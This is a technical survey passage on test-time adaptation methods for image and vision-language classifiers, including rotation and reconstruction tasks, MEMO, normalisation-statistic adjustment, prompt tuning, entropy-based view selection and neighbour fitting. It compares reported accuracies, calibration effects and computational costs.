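ℓₘ(θₑ − η∇ℓₛ) ≈ ℓₘ(θₑ) − η ∇ℓₘ·∇ℓₛ

The classification loss therefore falls if the two gradients have a positive dot product. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth, convex losses. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so they also measured the relationship across 75 sets of corrupted images. The average dot product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in test error.

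Computing ∇ℓₘ requires the correct label, so a deployed system can't check the condition for a new input. A builder can check it in advance on labelled images with similar corruptions, and look for another task if the average dot product isn't positive. A positive average doesn't guarantee that every image benefits.

The made-up task also has to be hard enough to require useful features, but not impossible. In one test on video frames, adaptation raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left accuracy on airplanes unchanged at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, which give a trivial hint about the angle. Without the margins, an airplane in an empty sky can look equally plausible at any angle.

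### Reconstructing hidden patches

Filling in missing parts of a picture is a more general task. Gandelsman and colleagues hide three quarters of a photograph's patches. An encoder computes features from the visible patches, and a decoder uses those features to predict the hidden pixels. The adaptation loss is the mean squared error of the predicted pixels.

They compared this task with rotation on five classes that look much the same at any angle, such as jellyfish, under four kinds of corruption. Over these 1,000 images, their results add up to a net loss of 18 correct answers for rotation and a net gain of 83 for reconstruction, each relative to the same system without adaptation. The two systems used different networks, so the task may not account for the whole difference.

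Gandelsman and colleagues again used a network with two branches. They started from an encoder and decoder already trained to reconstruct images, froze the encoder and trained only a class branch on its features. Training both branches with the joint loss above gave lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training the encoder for classification also worked poorly, because the encoder developed features useful only for recognition, which the reconstruction steps at prediction time then destroyed.

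At prediction time, each gradient step uses 128 copies of the photograph, each with a different random mask. The network then classifies the unmasked photograph. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters more than usual because there are no labels to show when to stop. Accuracy eventually fell with more steps of AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's change, but was still rising after 20 steps of gradient descent with momentum.

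Other kinds of data need other tasks. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, a 2026 method for long videos, has the network predict the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) replaces some measurements in a patient's hospital records with values drawn from the data and has the network recover the originals. It more often replaces measurements that the ventilation forecast depends on heavily, to keep the made-up task close to the real one.

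Lu and Nemati also derive a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no forecast, and under their assumptions, the lowest achievable error rate is at most

½ H(Yₘ | Yₛ)

where H(Yₘ | Yₛ) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the true label Yₘ once the answer to the made-up task, Yₛ, is known. This supports hiding informative measurements. It can't explain why rotation works. A randomly chosen angle contains no information about the class, so with two equally common classes the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and the bound is 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

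### Choosing a loss for the problem

Adaptation can use any loss that needs no label. *Tailoring* (Alet, Bauza and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing a loss that expresses something the builder already knows about correct answers, and minimising it separately for each input. Its clearest example uses a network that predicts how five bodies move under gravity, rather than a classifier. The adaptation loss is the change in the system's total energy and momentum over the predicted motion.

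Ten gradient steps on this loss reduced the network's prediction error by 7.5%. Adjusting the predicted motion directly to satisfy the same conservation laws reduced it by only 0.7%. Alet and colleagues suggest that changing the weights tends to produce more natural corrections. Adapting one set of weights to 6,400 inputs together reduced the error by 3.6%, so fitting each input separately worked better in this case. A prediction can have a low loss and still be wrong. For example, predicting that nothing moves conserves energy and momentum perfectly.

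The joint loss of Sun and colleagues trains the network to classify well before the update, although the system will classify after it. Alet and colleagues' second method, meta-tailoring, includes the update in training. In the notation introduced earlier, where T is the update procedure and R(x) the reference examples, the training problem is

minimise over θ: Σ ℓₘ(f(xᵢ; T(θ, R(xᵢ))), yᵢ)

For each training example, the program adapts the weights without using the label, measures the adapted network's loss, and changes the starting weights θ to reduce that loss. On the gravity problem, this method cut the error by 36.0% with ten adaptation steps at prediction time and by 26.3% with none. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change in training, which requires no extra computation at prediction time.

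Adapting a whole network separately to each input is inefficient on a graphics card, which is fastest when it applies the same weights to many inputs. Alet and colleagues therefore add a scale γ and a shift β to each hidden unit, turning its output h into γh + β, and adapt only these numbers, which make up about 1% of the network. Starting every scale at 1 and every shift at 0 leaves the network's outputs unchanged before adaptation, so the technique also works with a trained model.

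For image classification, Alet and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which is low when two altered copies of an image have similar features and different images do not. Meta-tailoring with this loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. Doubling the number of labelled images gave about the same gain. The main limitation is that the builder has to write the prior knowledge as a formula, which is easy for the conservation of energy but hard for most facts about photographs.

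### MEMO

With photographs, a builder usually knows at least that certain alterations leave the class unchanged. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, turn this knowledge into a loss that needs no extra branch and no special training. The network only has to output class probabilities and have weights that gradient steps can change. For a test input x, the algorithm has four lines:

1. Draw B augmentations at random and apply them to x, giving copies x̃₁, …, x̃_B.
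2. Average the predictions, p̄ = (1/B) Σ p(x̃ᵢ; θ), and compute the marginal entropy H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c), summed over the classes c.
3. Take one gradient step on all the weights to reduce H(p̄), giving θ′.
4. Predict the class with the highest probability in p(x; θ′).

AugMix generates the augmentations by blending the results of several random sequences of simple image operations. They don't have to match the augmentations used in training. The last line uses the original input, so the copies affect the answer only through the weights. The system then resets the weights to θ.

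In the example with labelled neighbours, the two-weight classifier had weights (1, −1) and gave the test input (1, 1.2) a score of −0.2, which meant class 0. Suppose that two altered copies of this input are (1.3, 1) and (1, 1.1). Their scores are 0.3 and −0.1, so their probabilities of class 1 are 0.574 and 0.475. The average is 0.525, which slightly favours class 1, so lowering the marginal entropy changes the weights to favour class 1 more strongly. A step of size η raises the test input's score by 0.059η, so the prediction changes to class 1 only if η is above 3.4. With three labelled neighbours, a step of 0.41 was enough. The gradient is small here because the averaged prediction is close to a tie. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so the same step could just as well change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

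### Why MEMO averages before computing the entropy

It might seem simpler to compute the entropy of each copy's prediction and minimise the average of those numbers. This average entropy is a different loss. Suppose that two copies get the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each has an entropy of

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325

so the average entropy is 0.325. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is log 2 = 0.693, the highest possible with two classes. The average entropy is fairly low because both copies get confident predictions, although the predictions contradict each other. The gap between the two losses, 0.368, measures this disagreement, and in general

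marginal entropy = average entropy + disagreement between the copies

A network can therefore reduce the average entropy to zero by predicting a different class for every copy with full confidence. To reduce the marginal entropy to zero, it has to predict the same class for all of them.

The two losses also push the predictions in different directions. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, work out how a gradient step on the marginal entropy would move the score of class c for copy j, if the scores could move freely:

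push = (1/B) p_j(c) Σ p_j(c′) log(p̄(c) / p̄(c′)), summed over the classes c′

In the example above, the averaged prediction is an exact tie, so every logarithm is zero and the step changes nothing. Now change the second copy's prediction to (0.2, 0.8), which makes the average (0.55, 0.45). The pushes on the score of class 1 are:

| Copy's prediction | Marginal entropy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
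| (0.9, 0.1) | +0.009 | +0.099 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | +0.016 | −0.111 |

Marginal entropy moves both copies towards class 1, the current leader. Average entropy moves each copy further towards the class it already favours.

With three or more classes, lowering the marginal entropy doesn't always bring the copies' predictions closer together. Suppose two copies of a photograph each get a probability of 0.90 for wolf, with the rest split equally between husky and fox, while a third gets 0.02 for wolf, 0.70 for husky and 0.28 for fox. On average, wolf is the most probable class, followed by husky and then fox. Because the third copy has almost no probability on wolf, the step mainly favours husky over fox for that copy. The push on its husky score is 0.045, compared with 0.007 for wolf, so it moves further towards husky even though the other two copies favour wolf. Sukumar and Thayasiyam prove the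 general condition under which this happens and conclude that the loss does not enforce agreement.

The two losses perform similarly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.5% to 19.6% with marginal entropy and to 20.0% with average entropy.

Resetting the weights after each input is essential with either loss, because a network that gives every image the same label with full confidence has an entropy of zero. MEMO tended towards this solution when Zhang and colleagues carried its weights over from one input to the next. Resetting prevents this because one step from the original weights is too little to reach that solution.

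### Adjusting normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of features and divide by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers in the range they were trained on. A static model uses means and standard deviations from its training data. Fog or noise can shift the features so far that these statistics no longer match them.

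The new values can come from the test images themselves, without labels or gradients. Even one photograph gives an estimate, because each channel has a value at many positions in the image, but the estimate also depends on what the photograph happens to show. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix it with the training value. For n test images, the mean becomes

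μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test

and the variance follows the same rule. N is the prior strength, which treats the training statistics as if they came from N images. With one test input and N = 16, the training statistics get a weight of 16/17 and the input's own statistics 1/17, or about 6%.

Suppose a channel had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, but has mean 3.4 and variance 0.32 on a foggy photograph. The mixed mean is 3.4/17 = 0.2 and the mixed variance is (16 + 0.32)/17 = 0.96. A feature value of 3.4, which the static model would pass on unchanged, becomes (3.4 − 0.2)/√0.96 = 3.27. The correction is small, but it happens in every normalisation layer.

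With N = 16, a single image was enough to make ResNet-50, a standard image network, more accurate on corrupted photographs. With N = 0, which ignores the training statistics, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to outperform the static model. They recommend setting N between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

MEMO makes this adjustment by default in networks with batch normalisation, using N = 16, and predicts with the mixed statistics. The adjustment doesn't help every network. Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit of adapting the statistics disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. For a similar network, Zhang and colleagues report that the single-image adjustment raised the error rate on ImageNet-A from 54.9% to 58.9%, so they left it out. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by using group normalisation, which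 always computes its statistics within one image.

### Test-time prompt tuning

CLIP allows another kind of adaptation because it takes text as well as images. The wording of the class phrases, such as "a photo of a wolf", affects its accuracy. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) keep the network fixed and adapt the wording to each image. The words "a photo of a" enter the text encoder as four tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. Tuning changes those numbers directly, so the result doesn't have to correspond to real words.

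The system makes 64 views of the test image, the original and 63 random crops. Some crops will miss the object, so it computes the entropy of the prediction for each view and keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy, about six views. It averages their predictions, takes one gradient step on the four tokens to lower the marginal entropy, and classifies the image with the new prompt. It resets the prompt to "a photo of a" before the next image. This is the same procedure as MEMO, except that it keeps only the confident views and updates far fewer parameters.

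When comparing implementations, it helps to check which entropy each one minimises, because descriptions of the objective differ. Shu and colleagues average the views' predictions first, then take the entropy of that average. *D-TPT*, a 2025 paper on improving the calibration of prompt tuning (how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy), describes their objective as the average of the views' separate entropies, which is a different loss, as the two-copy example shows.

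Shu and colleagues also tried updating all of CLIP, only its text encoder, and only its image encoder. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and updating all of the image encoder's weights gave the smallest, probably because this distorts features that CLIP learned from a huge collection of images. *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization* (2024) describes a method that instead trains small low-rank adapters inside the image encoder and leaves CLIP's own weights frozen.

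Prompt tuning uses the AdamW optimiser and restarts it for every image. On its first step, AdamW uses only the sign of each gradient, so each number in the prompt moves by about 0.005, however large or small its gradient is. Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that the direction of the update depends on which classes lead in the averaged prediction, even if the lead is narrow. A tiny lead can therefore change the prompt about as much as a large one.

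### How much the gradient step contributes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect of each stage of this procedure on ImageNet-A by changing one stage at a time and reusing the same views. Selecting confident views raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points, the method of combining their predictions accounted for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The gain from selection is so large partly because random crops lower accuracy. Accuracy was about 40% before selection and 59% after it, while Shu and colleagues measured 47.9% for the same version of CLIP without crops.

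The result for the gradient step applies to systems that take their answer from the averaged prediction of the selected views. A system that classifies only the original image, as MEMO does, uses the copies only in the gradient step, so without that step it would be the static model. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in shared code and did find some benefit from more optimisation. Prompt tuning's accuracy rose from 52.0% after one step to 56.1% after 20, but the computation took 15 times as long. Using more views with a single step raised accuracy by about as much.

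The accuracy of prompt tuning also depends on its step size, which nobody can tune for an unlabelled input. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy differed by 5.3 percentage points between the best and worst step sizes.

### Current methods for single inputs

The leading methods of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the 64 views and the selection step, but differ in what they do after selection. None of those in this table needs to store information from earlier inputs.

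| Method | What it does with the views | What changes | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Lowers the marginal entropy of confident views | Four prompt tokens | Yes |
| TPS | Lowers the entropy of confident views | A shift of each class's text features | Yes |
| CARVE | Lowers a loss for several findings per scan | Normalisation parameters | Yes |
| ZERO | Lets confident views vote | Nothing | No |
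| MTA | Finds the densest group of view features | Nothing | No |
| Crop-area selection | Averages views that are confident and cover much of the image | Nothing | No |

TPS had the highest average accuracy of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested on four variants of ImageNet. It adds a small correction to each class's text features after the text encoder has computed them, so the encoder doesn't have to run again. A single step achieved nearly all of the gain, and further steps added less than 0.8 percentage points. TPS is even more sensitive to step size than prompt tuning is, and its accuracy differed by 7.1 points between the best and worst step sizes.

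*When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) introduces CARVE, which applies the same idea to three-dimensional medical scans. Random crops could remove what a doctor is looking for, so CARVE makes its copies by adding slight noise and moving the scan by small distances. Because a scan can show several findings at once, it estimates how many labels apply and uses a loss designed for that number, instead of pushing the prediction towards a single class. It resets after every scan.

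The methods without a gradient step change no weights, so strictly speaking they are a form of averaging over augmentations. They are included here because they are direct alternatives to prompt tuning and need less computation. ZERO gives each confident view one vote for its top class. Suppose the system keeps three views with predictions (0.55, 0.45), (0.55, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.95). Their average is (0.38, 0.62), which favours class 2, but class 1 wins the vote by two to one. Voting limits the influence of a single overconfident crop. MTA uses the views' features instead of their predictions. It finds the point where they are most concentrated, which reduces the influence of unusual crops, and compares that point with the class texts.

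Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, regardless of which class it favours, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) get the same score. This is a weakness of all methods that select views by entropy. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested how much it matters on images where the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view is right, which make up 49% to 73% of all errors. They used half of each image's views to identify these cases and the other half for the test. Given one correct and one incorrect view, entropy ranked the correct one higher only 50.3% of the time, compared with 78.8% over all images. Selecting views by entropy gave the right answer for 20% of these images, selecting at random for 17%, and selecting with knowledge of the correct label for 84%.

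One response is to improve the entropy formula. Tsallis entropy,

H_q(p) = (1 − Σ p(c)^q) / (q − 1)

becomes the ordinary entropy as q approaches 1. Lower values of q give more weight to the small probabilities that a prediction spreads over unlikely classes. Using q = 0.5 to select views gave higher accuracy than ordinary entropy on 11 of 15 datasets. ADTE, a 2026 method, goes further and gives each class its own value of q, so that its score does depend on which class a view favours. This added about half a percentage point. A builder should check where those values come from, because a system that estimates them from earlier inputs no longer treats each input independently.

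Sukumar and Thayasiyam's own method uses information from outside the network. The program that makes the crops knows how much of the image each one covers, between 8% and 100%. Their method ranks the views by area and by confidence, and keeps those with the best weighted average of the two ranks:

(1 − ω) × rank by confidence + ω × rank by area

Using area improved on ordinary entropy for 14 of 15 datasets, by an average of 0.98 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because the researchers used labelled data to choose ω and the number of views to keep, but left the entropy method at its standard setting. They tested and rejected two explanations for why area helps, and have no other. Combining area with Tsallis entropy brought no reliable further gain.

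Some recent methods look similar but keep a memory of features from other images. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) describes a method that takes CLIP's three most likely classes for an image and checks how well the image's features fit with stored features from each class. The method uses no gradients and reaches a higher average accuracy than prompt tuning across 11 datasets. When there are no labelled training images, the stored features come from earlier test inputs, labelled with the system's own predictions. The answer for one image can then depend on which images came before it, so Oh and colleagues average their results over three random orderings of the test images.

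## When adaptation is worth its cost

When inputs come from the same source as the training data, fitting a model to each input's labelled neighbours brings a modest gain that shrinks as the static model grows. Under distribution shift, adapting to altered copies of the input can bring much larger gains. With recent vision-language models, however, combining the predictions for those copies without adapting the model often works about as well and takes less computation.

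### Why a model can gain from data it has already seen

Hübotter and colleagues improved an ImageNet classifier by retraining it on photographs from its own training set. They attribute the gain to the model being too small to represent everything in that set at once. A static model must handle all thousand classes with one set of weights, whereas a model adapted to one input can give up accuracy on irrelevant classes to fit the relevant ones more closely.

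To make this precise, they assume that networks represent concepts, meaning recognisable properties such as fur or stripes, as directions in feature space. The correct output is a weighted sum of the concepts present in the input:

y = w·Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) lists the strengths of all d₁ concepts, at most s of which are present in any one input. The network computes only d₂ features, where d₂ is much smaller than d₁, so many of the concepts have to share coordinates.

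An example with three concepts and two features shows the difficulty. Suppose the network represents the concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each input contains exactly one concept, and the correct output is always 1. The three vectors sum to zero, so the three outputs also sum to zero for any weights and can't all be 1. If the neighbourhood contains only the first two concepts, the weights (1, 1.73) give the correct output for both. They give −2 for the third, which does no harm if the system resets before the next input.

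This is the worst possible arrangement of three concepts. If the directions are random, the average squared error of the best single set of weights in this kind of problem is

1 − d₂/d₁

which is 1/3 for three concepts and two features, and 0.875 for 4,096 concepts and 512 features. For a model fitted to k neighbours, Hübotter and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the squared error is at most a constant times

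σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts enters only through a logarithm, so a local fit can cope with a very large number of concepts as long as few of them matter nearby.

The formula describes a trend but can't predict the gain in a real system. With 4,096 concepts, 16 of them present at a time, and 50 neighbours, it gives an error of about 1.8σ² before multiplying by the unknown constant. An estimate with an error larger than the noise would not be useful. With 600 neighbours the error falls to 0.15σ², but a larger neighbourhood brings in more concepts, which adds further error.

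### Testing the explanation on ImageNet

Nobody can observe the true concepts, so Hübotter and colleagues approximated them with a sparse autoencoder. This network turns CLIP's 512 features into a list of 4,096 numbers, sets all but 16 to zero, and reconstructs the features from those 16. Photographs that were close in CLIP's features were about equally close in the sparse list, so searching in feature space finds images that share concepts.

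They then fitted a local classifier to each test image's 50 neighbours, with a penalty for each concept it used. A typical neighbourhood contained about 180 concepts, but the classifier used only about 40. Its accuracy was 72.64%, compared with 71.45% for a static classifier on the same concepts. Restricting it to the test image's own 16 concepts reduced its accuracy to 71.51%, so some of the useful concepts must appear only in the neighbours.

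Ordinary adaptation, which has no such penalty, raised accuracy on the reconstructed features from 71.26% to 72.56%, almost the same result. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that ordinary training also settles on a few concepts without the penalty. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two adapted classifiers disagreed on about 11% of the test images, far more than the 1.3% net gain.

Reconstruction discards useful information, which lowers these accuracies. With CLIP's original features, 600 neighbours and 50 gradient steps, accuracy rose from 78.33% to 79.39%. That is about 530 more correct answers on 50,000 images, or about 5% fewer errors. The standard errors are just under 0.2 points, so the gain is real but small.

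### The gain shrinks as the model grows

If adaptation compensates for a lack of capacity, it should help small models most. On handwritten digits, adaptation raised the accuracy of a small network with 50 features from 94.51% to 97.62%, removing 57% of its errors. It removed only 31% of the errors made by the more accurate digit network described earlier.

Hübotter and colleagues compared adapted and static models in three series: digit networks with 280 to 86,000 weights, ImageNet classifiers with 0.4 to 6 million weights on top of fixed CLIP features, and language models from the Qwen2.5 family. In each series, the adapted models did better, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They could adapt language models only up to 7 billion parameters on their graphics card, so the largest static model, with 32 billion, has no adapted counterpart.

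More training data had the opposite effect, widening the gap slightly when the data grew from 1% of the training set to all of it and the model stayed the same size. This is probably because a larger store contains closer neighbours, while the static model has no extra capacity for the additional data. Even a large network can therefore be too small for a large and varied dataset.

The theory leaves out several things that matter in practice. It covers predicting a number instead of a class, and it requires the local fit to use few concepts, which real training does not. It does not account for the starting weights, which can decide the answer when there are few neighbours. Its comparison with a static model uses a target that is always 1, which a layer with a bias term (a constant added to the score) could fit perfectly. A bias term would not be enough in general, when the correct output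 varies across many concepts. The theory also assumes that test inputs resemble the training data, so it gives no reason to expect adaptation to help in fog.

### Larger gains in language modelling

Hardt and Sun measured much larger gains on text. Training the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 neighbours improved its predictions for 21 of the 22 kinds of text in the Pile. The exception was a collection of books, where the score worsened from 0.96 to 1.00 bits per byte.

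They also tested the closest equivalent of a neighbour vote, which mixes the model's prediction of the next token with the token frequencies among the neighbours. The best mixture gave the neighbours a weight of only 2% and scored 0.99 bits per byte over the whole Pile, compared with 1.07 for the static model and 0.85 after training on the neighbours. This was a simplified version, because the original technique searches again for every token, which would have taken too much computation on the Pile.

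Training on the first half of each test text and predicting the second half scored 1.03. This method needs no store, and it did better than training on neighbours for two of the three book collections and for video subtitles. Evidently, a text's own opening can be more useful for training than similar texts by other writers.

Adaptation closed most of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model used without adaptation. But GPT-Neo had trained on the whole Pile, while the neighbours gave GPT-2 kinds of text it had rarely seen, so the result does not show that adaptation can replace size. Adaptation also improved GPT-Neo, even though its neighbours came from its own training data. That result is closer to the ImageNet case. These gains may not carry over to an image classifier.

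### When an unlabelled loss points the right way

Without labels, adaptation reduces a substitute for the true classification loss. Sun and colleagues' condition for this to help is that the gradient of the adaptation loss, g, has a positive dot product with the gradient of the true loss. The size of the step matters as well. If β bounds how fast the gradient of the true loss can change, the true loss is certain to fall only for step sizes

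η < 2 (∇ℓ_true·g) / (β ‖g‖²)

so weakly aligned gradients leave room only for small steps.

Checking the condition requires the true label. For entropy, it is easy to see why no substitute will do. Take a two-class model that gives an input the score z, and hence class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If class 1 is correct, the derivatives of the entropy and the true loss with respect to z are

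−z p(1 − p) and −(1 − p)

and their product is positive only when z is positive, which means that the model already predicts class 1. Lowering the entropy of a single prediction therefore helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. Replacing the true label with the model's own prediction makes the product positive every time, so a check of that kind would approve every update.

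Altered copies can correct an error only if their predictions differ from the prediction on the original. In the two-weight example used for MEMO, a gradient step changes the answer from class 0 to class 1 only if the step size is above 3.4, while averaging the copies' predictions gives class 1 without a gradient step. Both methods can fix an error if class 1 is correct, or introduce one if class 0 is. Averaging is therefore the natural baseline for any method that adapts a classifier using altered copies.

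### MEMO on corrupted and unusual photographs

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on three test sets. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions such as noise and blur to ordinary photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassifies. The table gives errors, so lower is better. The ImageNet-C figures are scaled by the errors of an older network, so they are not plain percentages.

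| Network and test set | Static | Average over copies | Adjusted normalisation | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
| RVT*-small, ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 |

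MEMO clearly beat averaging on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Averaging increased the error on ImageNet-C, probably because further alterations make a corrupted photograph even harder to recognise. MEMO avoids this problem by taking its final answer from the unaltered input. On ImageNet-A, averaging did better with both networks, but MEMO did better with a larger network first trained on billions of Instagram photographs. Averaging reduced that network's error from 54.9% to 49.1%, and MEMO reduced it to 43.2%.

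MEMO adjusts the normalisation statistics as well as taking a gradient step, and how much the gradient step adds depends heavily on the network. On ImageNet-C, the adjustment alone accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points gained with ResNet-50, but only 1.4 of the 8.8 gained with RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness.

The choice of loss mattered less. With RVT*-small, minimising the average entropy instead of the marginal entropy gave errors of 41.2, 44.2 and 69.7 on the three test sets, all within 0.6 of MEMO. A loss that rewards agreement between copies but not confidence did somewhat worse than MEMO on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of small photographs, with an error of 15.3% compared with 14.7%.

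On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging predictions over augmented copies of each image reduced the error from 9.2% to 7.3%. MEMO, which adds a gradient step, reduced it by the same amount. When the test images resemble the training images, the whole benefit seems to come from using the copies.

### Results with stronger models

MEMO's results date from 2021 and use networks that are weak by current standards. *The Illusion of Progress?* tested later single-image methods in a shared codebase, using SigLIP, a vision-language model considerably more accurate than the early versions of CLIP. The table gives accuracy in percent. Prompt tuning and TPS take gradient steps, while MTA and ZERO only combine the views.

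| Test set | Static | Prompt tuning | TPS | MTA | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 68.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 46.7 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Ten specialised datasets | 73.9 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 71.4 |

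The gains are about two points on most versions of ImageNet and much larger on ImageNet-A. On the specialised datasets, which cover subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, only one of the seven methods tested, prompt tuning, improved on the static model, and only by 0.2 points.

Models that have already learned from labelled examples gain less from adaptation. MaPLe is a version of CLIP whose prompts were tuned on 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. Its accuracy on the specialised datasets averaged 64.6% without adaptation, 65.3% with prompt tuning at prediction time and 64.4% with ZERO. Some datasets had large losses, such as satellite images, where ZERO reduced MaPLe's accuracy from 50.4% to 41.9%.

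Comparisons that don't run every method in the same setting can give different results. Oh and colleagues list TPS at 71.5% and ZERO at 69.3% on ImageNet with a CLIP model, a difference of 2.1 points before rounding, compared with less than half a point in the table above. They also list prompt tuning at 73.9% on ImageNet-R, below static CLIP's 77.6%, although in the shared-code tests it improved on the static model on that dataset for both SigLIP and a smaller CLIP. The models differ, so the figures don't directly contradict one another, but differences in model files, class-phrase wording and test procedure can easily be as large as the gains from adaptation.

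### Whether the weight update matters

In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina and colleagues (2024) argued that the gradient step is mostly unnecessary. According to Sukumar and Thayasiyam's summary of the proof, lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction rarely changes its top class. The step favours the class that already leads, so it usually only increases that class's margin.

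Farina and colleagues also found that augmentation makes CLIP overconfident, so their method, ZERO, counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. It does this by setting the softmax temperature, which controls how sharply scores turn into probabilities, to zero.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam's tests support the argument. MEMO's gradient step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of the 54 configurations they tried, and the gradient step in prompt tuning had no measurable effect on it. They give a partial explanation: a view contributes nothing to the gradient when the model assigns all the probability to one class, so selecting the most confident views keeps those with the least influence on the update. Their tests used samples of 2,000 images per dataset, too few to reliably detect differences below about half a point, and they reimplemented the common procedure instead of running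 the original programs.

These findings concern the averaged prediction, whereas MEMO classifies the original image after the update, and it beat averaging by a wide margin on ImageNet-C. The two results are compatible because the original image is easier to classify than heavily altered copies, and the gradient step can shift its prediction towards the class the model tends to predict for the copies without making their average more accurate. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because their averaging baseline neither adjusted the normalisation statistics nor discarded unhelpful copies. A fairer test would give both methods the same selected copies and the same normalisation statistics.

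In the SigLIP table, TPS beats ZERO on four of the six rows, which suggests that an update can be better than a vote. But MTA takes no gradient steps and comes within 0.6 points of TPS on every row, so ZERO may lose more because it discards confidence than because it leaves the weights unchanged. If two classes are nearly tied in every view, as often happens with similar species or aircraft, a vote counts a lead of one percentage point the same as a lead of ninety.

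For vision-language models, most of the remaining gain in accuracy seems to depend on which views the system uses. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that a selector that knows the correct label was 12 to 27 percentage points more accurate than selection by entropy when both kept the same number of views. No deployed system can reach that limit, but this gap is much larger than the one between TPS and ZERO, which is at most 3.3 points in the SigLIP table.

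### Confidence after adaptation

Adaptation can make a system that reports probabilities less useful even as it raises accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress?* measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy among predictions made with similar confidence. For a small CLIP model on the five versions of ImageNet, this error was 6.1 percentage points without adaptation, 16.4 with prompt tuning, 21.0 with MTA and 36.5 with TPS. The paper left ZERO out of the comparison because that method returns a class without a confidence.

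The same methods also made it harder to recognise inputs from unknown classes. The benchmark left out half of each dataset's class names and measured whether the model was less confident on images from the missing classes. Adaptation reduced the score on this test by 0.6 to 4.1 points out of 100.

Labelled neighbours can cause a similar problem. In the ImageNet experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, adaptation raised accuracy but also average cross-entropy on the test images. The adapted model had lower loss than the original on images that at least one of them classified correctly, so the increase must come from images that both got wrong, where the adapted model gave even less probability to the correct class. Hübotter and colleagues attribute those cases to noisy labels, but they are still confident errors for a system that acts on its confidence.

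### What each prediction costs

A forward pass runs an input through the network, and a backward pass computes the gradients. A backward pass through all the weights takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The counts below are for one test input.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 1 | 0 | No |
| Vote among stored neighbours | 1 | 0 | Yes |
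| Final layer fitted to neighbours | 1 | Final layer only | Yes |
| Whole model trained on 50 neighbours | At least 51 | At least 50 | Yes |
| Average or vote over 64 copies | 64 | 0 | No |
| MEMO with 64 copies | 65 | 64 | No |
| Prompt tuning with 64 views | 64 images, each class phrase twice | Each class phrase once | No |
| Reconstruction, 20 steps of 128 copies | 2,561 | 2,560 | No |

The reconstruction figures overstate the difference somewhat, because the encoder processes only a quarter of each masked copy. Even so, reconstruction takes by far the most computation of any procedure in the table.

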